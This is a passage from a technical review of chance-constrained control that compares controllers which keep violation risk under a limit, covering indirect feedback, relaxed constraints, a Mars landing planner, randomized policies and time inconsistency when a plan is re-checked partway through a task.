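| Controller | Cost, ε = 10% | Violations | Cost, ε = 20% | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Jones, limit on the long-run average | 2.5 | 10.3% | 1.7 | 19.6% |
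| Shi and Jones, limit on the average at every step | 2.8 | 9.3% | 1.8 | 19.1% |
| Korda and colleagues, known distribution | 4.1 | 9.9% | 2.3 | 20.0% |
| Korda and colleagues, worst case | 9.4 | 9.9% | 5.2 | 19.9% |
| Oldewurtel and colleagues | 6.9 | 9.5% | 2.0 | 20.8% |
| Robust MPC | 12.5 | 0% | 12.5 | 0% |

All the adaptive methods used nearly the whole allowance, yet at ε = 10% their costs differed almost fourfold. A controller can therefore use up its allowed violations at times when they barely lower the cost. The comparison used a single sequence of disturbances, and Shi and Jones ran the competing methods themselves. In a separate test with errors in the model, both versions of their controller stayed within their limits in all 30 trials.

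Adaptive margins can create a new instability near the limit, because the controller now changes its own cutoff. With ε = 10% and η = 1, a single violation lowers the score from 1 to 0.1. The planner then goes from ignoring disturbances to preparing for nearly the worst case, and it takes nine steps without a violation to return. Shi and Jones warn that this oscillation can occur when η is too large. In their simulation, the method of Oldewurtel and colleagues oscillated noticeably, and at ε = 20% its running average reached 28%. When η is too small, the margins adjust slowly and part of the allowance goes unused. Shi and Jones set η by hand, in most runs to half of ε.

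A limit on the average also does little to control when violations occur. After 1,000 comfortable hours, a 5% limit on the average would permit 52 uncomfortable hours in a row. When only the long-run average was limited, the running violation rate in Shi and Jones's simulation reached 25% at one point, although ε was 10%.

The reactor could not recover its unused allowance in this way. When the controller has no violations to spare, Shi and Jones's rule would make it aim no higher than 9.0, which keeps the temperature from exceeding 10. As the reserve of violations grows, the bound rises to 9.1, then 9.15, and approaches 9.2 but never exceeds it. The violation rate therefore stays below 10% however long the controller has gone without a violation. Adaptation can recover allowance lost to cautious margins, but the reactor's unused 10% is due to its limited cooling.

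## Unbounded disturbances: what to do when no plan meets the limit

The reactor's bound of 9.2 guarantees a feasible plan because the disturbance never exceeds 1. If the disturbance is Gaussian with the same standard deviation, 0.577, no bound can guarantee one. Above a temperature of 10.36, even full cooling leaves more than a 20% risk at the next step, so the controller has no feasible plan. From a planned temperature of 9.2, one disturbance in 44 pushes the temperature above 10.36. A bound of 7.5 reduces this to one in 2.7 million, but a controller that replans every second still encounters about twelve such disturbances a year.

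Lowering the bound further reduces production and never brings the probability to zero. The problem disappears only if the command can undo any disturbance in one step, as in the converter test without a command limit.

Controllers that face unbounded disturbances therefore need a fallback rule to set the command when no plan meets the limit. Knaup and Tsiotras (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, review the existing proofs of recursive feasibility for such disturbances, all of which relax either the plan's starting state or the safety constraints.

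### Planning from the predicted state

Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, keep the constraints and change the starting state. Before the controller starts, engineers choose a fixed rule that corrects deviations from the plan and compute the margins from it, as Lorenzen and colleagues do. At each step, the controller does the following:

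1. It measures the state x and looks up the state z that its previous plan predicted for this moment. The deviation is e = x − z.
2. It searches for the planned commands with the lowest expected cost. It computes the cost from x but applies the tightened constraints to a planned path that starts from z.
3. It carries out the first planned command plus the fixed correction for e.
4. It stores the next planned state, which becomes z at the next step.

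The measured state affects only the cost and the correction, so no disturbance can make the constraints infeasible. The rest of the old plan, extended by one step of the fixed rule, always satisfies them. Because the controller never resets the planned state z to the measured state, the deviation keeps the distribution that the engineers computed in advance, and z stays at least the corresponding margin away from the limit. The actual state therefore breaks the limit with probability at most ε at each step, given the state at the start of the task.

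Suppose each step adds a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres to the cart's position, and the fixed rule corrects half of any deviation. The standard deviation of the cart's position around its plan then settles at 0.577 metres. With ε = 1%, the planned position must stay at least 1.343 metres from the line, so it can go no further than 8.657 metres.

Suppose a push carries the cart to 9.9 metres. The controller still plans from 8.657 and treats the other 1.243 metres as a deviation. The fixed rule corrects half of it, which takes the cart back to about 9.28. The cart then has about a 7.5% probability of crossing the line at the next step. This doesn't violate a limit on the probability calculated at the start of the task.

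This method has difficulty with hard command limits because the correction grows with the deviation. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint*, note that under unbounded disturbances such limits can hold only if the machine settles by itself and the engineers use no correction. Otherwise the command limit also has to be a chance constraint.

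### Resetting the prediction

A controller that always plans from z gives up information when the measured state would also allow a feasible plan. In 2013, Farina and co-authors proposed reconditioning, which resets the prediction to the measured state when that state is feasible and keeps the old prediction otherwise. Köhler and Zeilinger explain that reconditioning can raise the violation rate above ε, even though each reset starts a new plan that meets the limit.

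Suppose the cart can plan to back up by at most 1 metre per step, resets whenever it can, and otherwise plans from the old prediction. After each reset it may aim at 8.837, with a risk of 1%. If a push carries it past 9.837, no plan from the measured position is feasible, so the controller plans from the old prediction. The cart's risk at the next step is then about 8%.

The cart's long-run violation rate is about 1.2%, above the 1% limit. The limit applies to all the futures that could follow a reset, taken together, but the cart uses the old prediction only in the unlucky ones because it resets again in the others. Adding up the risk since the last reset doesn't account for this selection.

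Resets are safe with symmetric margins if the noise is Gaussian or has another distribution with a single central peak, because moving the deviation towards zero can only raise the probability that it stays within a symmetric interval. With a one-sided margin, a cart that a random push has moved away from the line loses that extra distance when it resets and aims for the limit again. A symmetric margin would be 1.487 metres instead of 1.343, so the cart would have to aim 14 centimetres shorter.

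Köhler and Zeilinger use this property to allow partial resets. Their planner starts from

(1 − θ) × predicted state + θ × measured state,

and chooses θ between 0 and 1 together with the plan. A value of 0 gives indirect feedback, and a value of 1 gives a full reset. Because θ = 0 always remains available, the controller always has a feasible plan.

The test used a stock-keeping problem in which each step adds random demand to a stock level, and the planner chooses an order that must stay between −1 and 1 with a probability of at least 80.6%. The table shows averages over 10,000 runs of 40 steps, with costs relative to a fixed rule that corrects half of the stock's deviation at each step.

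| Controller | Cost | Order within its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule without constraints | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Interpolated starting state | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| Predicted or measured state, chosen by the planner | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Indirect feedback | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| Fixed rule | 100% | 91.7% |
| Reset whenever feasible | 153% | 93.5% |

The interpolation lowers the cost by only one percentage point compared with indirect feedback. Resetting whenever possible is much worse, because after a reset the deviation is zero and the order may not exceed 0.25 in either direction. If the controller keeps the prediction, it can add the correction to this 0.25.

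Indirect feedback also has weaker requirements, since it allows one-sided margins and disturbances that depend on one another. In an example by Hewing and colleagues, a building's heating has to keep four rooms between 20 and 23.5 °C with 90% probability at each hour. The disturbance is the outside temperature, and a cold evening usually means a cold night.

Knaup and Tsiotras extend the method of starting each plan from a prediction to cover machines whose dynamics change over time. Their planner starts from the mean and covariance predicted in the last plan, rather than from a single predicted state, and it can choose new corrections at each step. It may reset to the measured state if that gives a feasible plan with a lower cost. Their proof of feasibility covers this option, but feasibility alone does not resolve Köhler and Zeilinger's objection about violation rates.

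### Keeping the measured state and relaxing the limit

Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene's 2025 scheme always plans from the measured state and enlarges the limits when it has to. Before the start, engineers place an ellipse inside the state limits and another inside the command limits. They also compute a margin that grows with the number of steps ahead. At each step, the controller does the following:

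1. It measures the state and starts the plan there.
2. It chooses the planned commands together with two factors, γₓ for the state limits and γᵤ for the command limits. Each factor is at least 1 and multiplies the size of the corresponding ellipse.
3. It minimizes the expected cost plus η × max(γₓ − 1, γᵤ − 1), where η is a large penalty weight.
4. It carries out the first command.

A plan always exists, because the factors can be as large as needed. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the best plan reliably. If the state is well inside the limits, both factors equal 1 and the controller follows the linear rule that would be best without constraints.

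The cart at 9.9 metres would back up by the full metre and aim at 8.9. Its risk at the next step is 1.4%, compared with 7.5% under indirect feedback. To make this plan feasible, the controller can move the line out by 6 centimetres in its calculation or raise the risk limit from 1% to 1.4%. Fiacchini and colleagues move the constraint, then work out the corresponding probability. Their probability bound guarantees nothing when the planned state itself lies outside the real limit.

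They prove that the corrected old plan needs, on average, no more relaxation at the next step than the controller uses now, provided the margin meets a condition. Under further conditions on the cost and the noise, they also prove that the expected factors return to 1 in the long run. A single run may still need a larger factor at any time after another large disturbance.

The relaxation is the smallest possible only if the penalty weight η is large enough. In the tests η is 100,000, so enlarging the limits by 1% adds 1,000 to the objective. If breaking a limit lowers the rest of the objective by more than that, the planner will break it even when a feasible plan exists.

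### The flat tyre and the reply

Fiacchini and colleagues object that planning from a predicted state is like ignoring a flat tyre because the probability of a puncture, computed before the journey, was low. They also find the schemes inconsistent, because all of them require a feasible plan from the measured state at the start of the task but not later. The controller can then replace the measured state with a prediction, and so accept a state that would have been unacceptable at the start.

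Hewing and colleagues made the case for indirect feedback seven years earlier. They evaluate the limit from the start of the task and prove that the actual machine meets it under repeated planning. They argue that reapplying the limit from every measured state can make the controller too cautious and often leads to infeasibility when disturbances are unbounded. The analogy also overstates how much their controller ignores the measured state, which affects the cost and the correction but not the constraints.

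The two sides defend different guarantees. Indirect feedback guarantees that if 1,000 carts start the same task, on average no more than 10 will be over the line at any given step. This suits a fleet operator, an insurer or the manager of a building with a comfort standard. It gives less protection to a person standing beyond the line when a cart reaches 9.9 metres, because the risk at that moment is 7.5%.

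Planning from the measured state guarantees that the plan meets the limit or relaxes it as little as the penalty allows, but it doesn't keep the long-run violation rate within the original limit. For the cart, the extra risk after large pushes raises that rate slightly above 1%, to about 1.06%. The rate could rise much further for a machine that needs many steps to recover. A later section discusses the same problem for a limit on a whole mission.

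The guarantee made at the start also depends on a correct model of the system. Hewing and colleagues tested this on a vehicle whose speed must stay below 3 with 80% probability. They did 1,000 runs of 100 steps in each round, and in the second round the engine had only a fifth of the strength used in the controllers' model.

| Controller | Correct model: cost; highest violation rate | Weak engine: cost; highest violation rate |
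|---|---|---|
| Plan never uses the measured state | 10.4; 10.3% | 130; 21.7% |
| Indirect feedback | 7.8; 8.0% | 91; 19.8% |
| Reset whenever feasible | 7.7; 6.9% | 146; 11.0% |
| Indirect feedback with a penalty on predicted violations | not tested | 117; 11.3% |

With a weak engine, indirect feedback violates the limit almost twice as often as the controller that resets. Its violation rate stays just under 20% only because the margins were cautious. The rate nearly halves if the controller adds a penalty whenever the mean state predicted from the measurement leaves the tightened limits, and the guarantee still holds under a correct model. The penalty makes the constraint handling depend on the measured state again, as Fiacchini and colleagues ask, but as a preference rather than a condition.

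### The double-integrator comparison

Fiacchini and colleagues tested their scheme on a double integrator, whose state is position and speed and whose command is acceleration. Position and speed must stay between −40 and 40 and the command between −10 and 10, each with ε = 10%. The cost sums the squared position, the squared speed and ten times the squared command over ten steps. The comparison scheme plans from the measured state if that is feasible and otherwise from the predicted state. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs from three starting points. The last column is the expected cost of the best linear rule without constraints, calculated from the matrices in their test.

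| Start (position, speed) | Relaxed limits | Comparison scheme | Linear rule, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−30, 0) | 2,951 | 2,956 | about 2,950 |
| (−40, 37) | 8,584 | 11,085 | about 8,570 |
| (−40, 40) | 9,999 | no feasible plan | about 9,960 |

The first starting point is well inside the feasible region, so the constraints make no difference and the costs match. The second is close to the boundary, where the relaxed scheme's cost is 23% lower.

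The last column suggests that a large part of this saving comes from braking harder than the limit allows. From (−40, 37), the linear rule without constraints starts with a command of −16.7, far outside the limit of 10. Any controller that keeps its first command within the limit has a cost of at least about 9,600 from this start. The relaxed scheme had a cost of 8,584, so its first command must have broken the limit. Fiacchini and colleagues ran it with no limit on the first command, which is the only one the machine carries out before it replans.

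The start at (−40, 40) shows why the comparison scheme can fail. A machine that moves at 40 and brakes at 10 needs a distance of 80 to stop. It comes to rest at a position of exactly 40, which leaves no room for a margin. Fiacchini and colleagues used this start to compare three ways of treating the first command:

| Limit on the first command | Average cost |
|---|---|
| None | 9,999 |
| Relaxed along with the other command limits | 11,552 |
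| Hard | 15,460 |

Without a limit on the first command, the state stayed within its planned region in all 1,000 runs. But at the first step in the table, the command violated its limit in every run, although the planned probability of meeting it was 90%. The earlier plan had limited that command while it was still in the future, but by the time the controller carried it out, it was the first command of a new plan and no longer had a limit.

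With a hard limit on the first command, the state was outside its planned region for the first four steps of every run. Fiacchini and colleagues acknowledge that the hard limit also invalidates their feasibility proof, because the next plan must obey a limit that the previous one did not. If a motor physically cannot exceed 10, the hard limit is the realistic case.

The comparison did not include indirect feedback or interpolation, so it provides little evidence about either. In the stock-keeping test, resetting whenever feasible cost almost twice as much as either method.

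### Discounting later violations

Another way to keep the measured state is to change what the limit counts. Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, limit a weighted sum of violation probabilities over the whole future:

P₀ + dP₁ + d²P₂ + … ≤ S.

Here P_k is the probability of a violation at step k, d is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and S is the allowance. Because d is below 1, the sum stays finite even if every step has some risk.

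After each step, the controller corrects its previous plan for the latest disturbance and calculates a bound on the weighted sum for this corrected plan from the measured state. This bound becomes the new allowance, so at least one plan always meets it. A bad disturbance raises the allowance, which relaxes the limit. But Yan and colleagues prove that d times the expected new allowance is at most the old allowance minus a bound on the current step's violation probability. Adding up these inequalities shows that the weighted sum, as seen from the start of the task, stays within the original S even though the controller plans from the measured state.

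The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the mean and variance of the disturbances but overstates the risk. In Yan and colleagues' test, with d = 0.9 and an allowance of S = 3.5, the weighted sum over 1,000 runs was about 0.83. A constant risk p at every step gives a sum of 10p, so the allowance corresponds to a 35% risk per step and the result to about 8%. The best linear rule without constraints has a Chebyshev bound of 4.7, which is above the allowance. Yan and colleagues don't report how often this rule actually broke the limit, so we can't tell from the test how many violations the constraint prevented.

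The discount also limits where the method is useful. With d = 0.9, a violation at step 44 counts about 1% as much as one at the start. If the fixed correction is the best linear rule without constraints, the controller's commands approach those of that rule over time. This may be acceptable for a short manoeuvre whose first steps are the dangerous ones, but for a reactor that runs for years, the constraint soon has almost no effect.

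### Limiting the size of violations

A chance constraint treats a cart one centimetre over the line the same as one a metre over. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026) extends indirect feedback to constraints that also depend on the size of violations. These include conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst ε share of cases introduced in the power-grid case, and entropic value-at-risk, which is never smaller than CVaR and so is at least as strict.

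The proof needs only two properties of the risk measure. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome must add the same amount to the measure, and raising some outcomes without lowering any must not lower the measure. The planned state always stays below the limit by at least the risk measure of the deviation. The actual state is the planned state plus the deviation, so its risk measure cannot exceed the limit.

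For Gaussian noise, each constraint requires a margin of a fixed number of standard deviations. The table gives the margins at ε = 1% and the cart's resulting planned position.

| Constraint | Margin in standard deviations | Planned position |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 2.33 | 8.66 m |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 2.67 | 8.46 m |
| Entropic value-at-risk | 3.03 | 8.25 m |

Schießl and colleagues tested the method on the DC-DC converter. They set a limit of 2 on the current's deviation and used the worst 40% of cases as the level, which is much looser than the level in the table. In 15,000 simulated runs for each risk measure, the controller met its constraint at every step.

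These constraints still average over everything that could have happened since the start. Under the CVaR constraint, a cart at 9.9 metres would have a planned position of 8.46, and the fixed correction would take it back to 9.18. Its probability of crossing the line at the next step would still be about 5%.

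## Planning a Mars landing under a limit on mission risk

Operators want to limit the probability of losing a lander at any point during its descent. For the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, operators on the ground decided whether to correct the course before atmospheric entry by comparing the estimated probability of a safe landing with a threshold. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, which correspond to risk limits of 9% and 4%. A change in Spirit's estimate from 91.1% to 90.9% could have changed the decision.

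Operators on Earth cannot make such decisions during the descent. When the rover Curiosity landed in 2012, a signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, and the descent took seven. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) proposes a planner that keeps the risk of the whole descent under a limit. It computes a policy, a rule that gives a command for every state the lander might reach, whereas the p-Sulu planner, work Ono also led, computes a single path with a fixed feedback term.

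### Three corrections during the descent

The model describes the lander by the point where it would land without further control. At each of three stages, the lander can move this point a limited distance, and a Gaussian error then shifts it.

| Stage | Largest correction | Error (three standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into the atmosphere | 3,000 m | 500 m |
| Powered descent | 20 m | 10 m |
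| Hazard avoidance | 6 m | 2 m |

The later stages can correct only a small part of the entry error, so the first aim point largely determines which terrain the lander reaches. Later corrections help it avoid nearby rocks and steep slopes.

The map covers a 2 by 2 kilometre square at the East Margaritifer site and was made from images taken from Mars orbit. Its one-metre resolution gives four million possible positions at each stage. Landing on an obstacle or a steep slope counts as a failure. The quantity to minimise is the length of the shortest drive from the rover's landing point to a set number of the nine science targets, labelled A to I.

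The Gaussian errors are an assumption. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram studied the same kind of landing earlier, in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis*. They note that nobody had a probability distribution for the errors of the two later stages, because the technology was new. They planned for the worst case at those stages and applied the risk limit only to the entry error.

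### Charging for violations

A planner can compute a policy by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last stage. This requires the objective and the constraint to be sums over stages, but the probability of at least one failure is not such a sum. Ono and colleagues use Boole's inequality to replace this probability with the expected number of violations, which is a sum over stages and is never smaller than the probability. They then add a penalty λ for each violation.

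Let g be the cost at a stage, and let I(x) be 1 if state x is a violation and 0 otherwise. At the last stage N, the total cost is

J_N(x) = g_N(x) + λI_N(x).

At each earlier stage k, the planner chooses the command u that gives the lowest expected total:

J_k(x) = min over u of E[g_k(x, u) + λI_k(x) + J_(k+1)(next x)].

One backward pass gives the best policy for a given λ. A second pass computes how many violations to expect under that policy:

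r_k(x) = I_k(x) + E[r_(k+1)(next x)].

The value of r at the start of the descent is the policy's estimated risk. It never rises when λ rises, so the planner can search for the right price as follows:

1. It tries λ = 0. If the resulting policy meets the limit, the search ends.
2. It finds the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. If this is above ε, the planner reports that no feasible policy exists.
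3. Otherwise, it takes a low price whose policy breaks the limit and a high price whose policy meets it. It tries a price between them and replaces one of the two with it, depending on whether the new policy meets the limit.
4. It stops when the distance between the two prices, multiplied by the risk left unused at the higher one, is small enough. It returns the policy for the higher price.

Brent's method, a root-finding procedure, picks each risk penalty to try. It is at least as fast as halving the search interval each time. In 40 runs with randomly placed science targets and a 0.1% risk limit, the search tried an average of 16 penalties and took an average of 188 seconds on a desktop processor. The lander would not have to run this search, because it could look up its corrections in a table computed in advance.

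The search also gives a bound on its own error. A policy that meets the limit pays at most λε for its violations, so its cost is at least the lowest total J₀ minus λε. The cost of the policy that the search returns is J₀ − λr. Its cost is therefore above that of the best feasible policy by at most

λ × (ε − r),

which is the price multiplied by the unused risk.

Ono and colleagues used a separate path-planning problem with 50 steps and five obstacles to check how much risk the method wastes. They simulated each policy 10,000 times.

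| Risk limit | Simulated failure rate | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

Boole's inequality accounts for the small difference between the last two columns. The failure rate in the last row is uncertain because it is based on about six failures. The lander can crash only at touchdown, so the inequality adds no conservatism if the planner counts violations only there.

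### Results on the Martian terrain

| Risk limit | Price λ found | Achieved risk | Expected drive | First aim point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m | near D |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.0160% | 644.82 m | near E |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | near E |

The planner uses nearly all of the permitted risk when the limit is 1% or 0.01%, but less than a sixth of it when the limit is 0.1%. The drive from the area around target D is shorter than from the area around E, but there are more obstacles near D. When the penalty on risk is just below 800, the best policy aims near D and its risk is above 0.1%. When the penalty is just above 800, the aim point jumps to E and the risk falls to about 0.016%. No penalty gives a risk of 0.1%, so the planner uses the safer policy.

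By the error bound, the unused risk makes the drive at most 0.67 metres (801 × 0.00084) longer than the shortest drive any policy could achieve within the limit.

The published expected drives are slightly inconsistent with the published values of λ. At λ = 725.2, the second policy would have a total of 644.94 and the first 644.99, so the search should have preferred the second. The figures agree if the published drives are values of the lower bound, J₀ − λε. The expected drives would then be 637.88, 645.49 and 645.55 metres, which changes none of the conclusions.

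The value of λ also shows how little extra driving a safer landing would require, which a mission team could not tell from the limit and the chosen aim point alone. At λ = 725, the planner treats the loss of the rover as equivalent to 725 metres of driving. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the drive by seven or eight metres, or about 1%.

### A policy that no price selects

The jump can be much more expensive on other terrain. Suppose that the limit is 1% and the planner has three policies:

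- A costs 10 and has no risk.
- B costs 9 and has a risk of 0.9%.
- C costs 4 and has a risk of 2%.

B is the best policy that meets the limit, but the search can never find it. With a penalty of λ per unit of risk, the totals are 10 for A, 9 + 0.009λ for B and 4 + 0.02λ for C. B's total is below A's only if λ is less than 111, and below C's only if λ is more than 454, so no value of λ gives B the lowest total. C has the lowest total up to λ = 300, and A does above that. The search therefore returns A, at a cost of 10.

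On a graph of cost against risk, a price can select only the policies where a straight line can touch the set from below. The line from A to C passes through a cost of 7.3 at a risk of 0.9%. B has the same risk but a cost of 9, which puts it above the line, so no price can select it.

A planner can reach the points on that line by choosing between A and C at random. A fair coin gives an average cost of 7 and an average risk of exactly 1%. The next table shows how the result depends on the limit.

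| Risk limit | Best fixed policy | Policy found by the price search | Weighted coin between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | A, cost 10 | A, cost 10 | C in 40% of runs, cost 7.6 |
| 1.0% | B, cost 9 | A, cost 10 | C in 50% of runs, cost 7.0 |
| 1.9% | B, cost 9 | A, cost 10 | C in 95% of runs, cost 4.3 |
| 2.0% | C, cost 4 | C, cost 4 | C in every run, cost 4.0 |

With fixed policies, the cost drops suddenly when the limit reaches 2%, and the price search makes the drop larger. With the coin, the average cost changes in proportion to the limit and responds gradually to errors in the estimates. If the estimated risk of C rises from 2% to 2.1%, the share of runs that use C falls from 50% to 47.6%, and the average cost rises from 7 to 7.14.

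Ono and colleagues tested how often the search misses the best fixed policy by reducing the landing to its first stage and comparing the search with a check of all four million aim points. The search found the best aim point in 24 of 100 runs, each with a risk limit of 0.1% and randomly placed science targets. In the other 76, the error stayed within the bound.

### Is a coin toss acceptable?

Choosing at random between the gap and the detour would remove the storeroom robot's sudden rise in cost where the gap's risk crosses 1%. At σ = 0.389 metres the gap's risk is 1.015%, so a robot that takes the gap on 98.5% of trips meets the limit on average. Its average cost is 10.2, compared with 25 for a robot that always takes the detour. At σ = 0.400 metres it would take the gap on 81% of trips, at an average cost of 12.9.

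The coin also reduces chattering. Suppose again that the gap's true risk is 0.95% and the robot runs 1,000 new simulations at each step. With a hard cutoff, it plans the detour 35% of the time. If it instead takes the gap with probability 1% divided by the estimated risk (or always, if the estimate is below 1%), it plans the detour about 7% of the time. It should draw its random number once per trip, because drawing a new one at every step would still make it change plans at about 13% of steps.

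The main objection to choosing a policy by coin toss is that the limit holds only on average over the toss. In the three-policy example, half of the runs use C and have a 2% risk, twice the limit. The toss happens before the controller moves, so the higher risk is known in advance. As with indirect feedback, a limit that holds on average suits the operator of a large fleet better than a person in the way of one cart. The operator could also assign A and C by rota instead of tossing a coin. A space agency with one lander cannot average the risk over a fleet.

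Randomness also makes the controller's behaviour harder to predict and its failures harder to investigate. The same measurements can lead to different actions, so engineers need a record of the controller's random numbers, as well as the measurements, to reproduce a failure.

If a failure has a definite cost, the coin offers no advantage. At a cost of 300 per failure, A, C and the coin all have a total cost of 10. Above 300, A has the lowest total, and below 300, C does. The coin is the best choice only when the limit is itself a requirement, for example because a regulator has set it. The coin then gives the lowest average cost that meets the limit as written, but a regulator who meant the limit to protect every run would have reason to forbid it.

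### The flipping-based policy

In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) study the coin toss more generally, in models where the next state depends only on the current state, the chosen action and chance. Their chance constraint requires that, from any safe state, the probability of staying safe for the next T steps be at least 1 − ε. They prove that some optimal policy tosses a weighted coin between at most two actions in each state, where the actions and the weight depend on the state.

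Two actions are enough for the same geometric reason as in the three-policy example. Each action can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected long-run reward and its probability of staying safe. A random choice among many actions gives a weighted average of their points. The best average that meets the limit lies on the edge of the region these averages fill, and every point on that edge is on a line segment between the points for two actions. The proof assumes that the reward, the dynamics and the safety boundary are continuous.

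The coin is unnecessary at ε = 0, because every action the policy might choose must then be free of risk, so it can take the best one. For trained policies with a single weight, Shen and colleagues give a condition under which randomising helps. Let J(ε) be the reward of the best fixed policy under limit ε. On any interval where J is strictly convex (its graph curves upwards), a mixture of two policies gets a higher reward than any fixed policy.

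Their practical algorithm uses existing methods of safe reinforcement learning, which train a policy by trial and error under a constraint:

1. Choose many risk limits at random between 0 and 1, and train one policy for each.
2. Estimate the average reward and the probability of staying safe for each policy.
3. Solve a linear program for the weights that give the highest average reward within the real limit. At most two policies need a weight above zero.
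4. At every time step, choose between these two policies at random with those weights.

Step 4 does not match step 3. The linear program averages the results of complete runs, which is correct if the controller picks one policy at the start and keeps it. A controller that picks again at every time step can behave differently from either policy. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, frequent switching can hold the vehicle in front of the obstacle, as measurement noise did in the simulations of Tuna and colleagues. The theorem about single states avoids this problem because it evaluates each action on the assumption that the policy keeps choosing at random afterwards.

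In the first test, a point moves from (0, 0) to (15, 15) past dangerous regions, with random disturbances to its movements. The reward is higher the sooner the point gets near the goal. With a limit of 17%, the best fixed policy that Shen and colleagues found goes around the dangerous regions and has a mean reward of 0.87. The flipping-based policy has a mean reward of 1.83 at the same 17% violation rate. It sometimes crosses between the regions and compensates by keeping farther away from them when it goes around. The advantage disappears at a limit of about 22%, where the fixed policy can also cross.

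The second set of tests uses Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. Shen and colleagues applied their algorithm to four existing training methods (CPO, PCPO, P3O and CUP) in two environments, PointGoal2 and CarGoal2. For CPO and PCPO on PointGoal2, the mixture raised the reward wherever the curve of reward against the cost limit was convex and made no difference elsewhere. The mixture's results also varied more across the five random seeds. Shen and colleagues attribute this to random noise in both trained policies and say engineers could reduce that noise.

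These tests limit the average cumulative cost of unsafe steps, not the probability of a violation. Shen and colleagues prove that such a limit can be strict enough to guarantee the chance constraint, but do not say how to choose settings that make it so. In Safety Gym, they found that the violation probability rises linearly with the average cost, and they infer that the gains carry over to chance constraints.

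### Finding the best fixed policy directly

Designers who reject the coin flip can search for B directly. Kuwata and colleagues did this for the entry stage. They computed the risk of every possible first aim point, discarded those above the limit and chose the one with the lowest cost from the rest. Their search doesn't use a penalty on risk, so the shape of the cost graph does not matter. The search is feasible because the first decision is a point on a map, with only a few million options.

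Larger problems need other methods. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) applies a separate constraint to each history of states, chosen so that the whole policy meets its chance constraint. It solved a problem with more than 10¹³ states in three minutes, and its solutions were typically a few percent worse than optimal. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal deterministic policy in polynomial time when the limit is on an average cost.

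All of these methods need a model of how likely each outcome is. If the controller has to learn the model from data, policies near the limit are the hardest to judge. Yi, Lu and Wu (2026), in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the model, simulate every fixed policy and keep those that meet the limit. The data they need grows as 1/d², where d is the smallest distance between any policy's probability and the limit. A single policy very close to the limit can therefore greatly increase the data needed, even if it is not the best policy.

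*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026), by two of the same researchers, improves on this. Their method adds the remaining safety budget to the state and computes a cautious upper bound on the violation probability by a backward recursion. The same data can then be used for all policies. The number of samples still grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is a safety margin below the limit, and Lu and Yi prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case. The number of simulations for the storeroom robot followed the same inverse-square law.

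The test used a simulated grid with 14 connection points and a battery that can charge, discharge or stay idle. The accumulated line overload may exceed a threshold with a probability of at most 15%. The comparison method limits the average overload tightly enough to guarantee that the 15% limit is met, and it picks one policy at random at the start of each run.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Best fixed policy under the limit on average overload | 4.45213 |
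| Best random mixture under the same limit | 4.45525 |
| Best fixed policy under the chance constraint | 4.46376 |

Randomising recovers about a quarter of the difference between the first and last rows. The rest comes from replacing the probability with an average. The table does not include a random mixture under the chance constraint itself, so it does not show that fixed policies are better than randomised ones. All three returns are within 0.3% of each other.

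The methods differ more in the data they need. With 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, Lu and Yi's method chose the best fixed policy in all 60 trials. The random mixture method found no policy that it could certify as safe with up to 10,000 samples. With a million, its average return was 4.45489.

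## Re-checking a risk limit partway through a task

The Mars planner computes its whole policy before the descent and applies the mission limit once. A controller that replans partway through has to decide which limit applies to the rest of the task.

Suppose a cargo boat must reach an island with at most a 10% risk of sinking. It can sail round a headland in seven hours or take a shortcut through a strait in four. There is a 50% chance of a storm, but the crew will only find out whether one is coming after two hours in the strait. The rest of the shortcut has a 20% risk of sinking in a storm and none in calm weather. The shortcut's overall risk is therefore 10%, so it meets the limit and is the best plan.

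If the storm comes and the controller applies the 10% limit again, the rest of the shortcut is infeasible, so the boat has to sail two hours back and then seven hours round the headland. This is time inconsistency, because the original plan already counted the storm at its true probability.

The controller can instead carry the remaining allowance forward. The allowance then becomes 20% in a storm and 0% in calm weather. This still averages 10%, and the controller keeps its original plan.

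| Rule | Hours, calm | Hours, storm | Average hours | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the allowance forward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10% |
| Apply the 10% limit afresh | 4 | 11 | 7.5 | 0% |
| Sail round the headland from the start | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0% |

The boat that re-applies the limit partway through takes longer on average than one that never enters the strait, and it is no safer. It loses time because its original plan didn't account for the re-check. Someone aboard during the storm faces a 20% risk, and an operator may reasonably want the limit to hold in every kind of weather. But that requirement has to be included in the plan from the start, and the planner would then choose the headland route.

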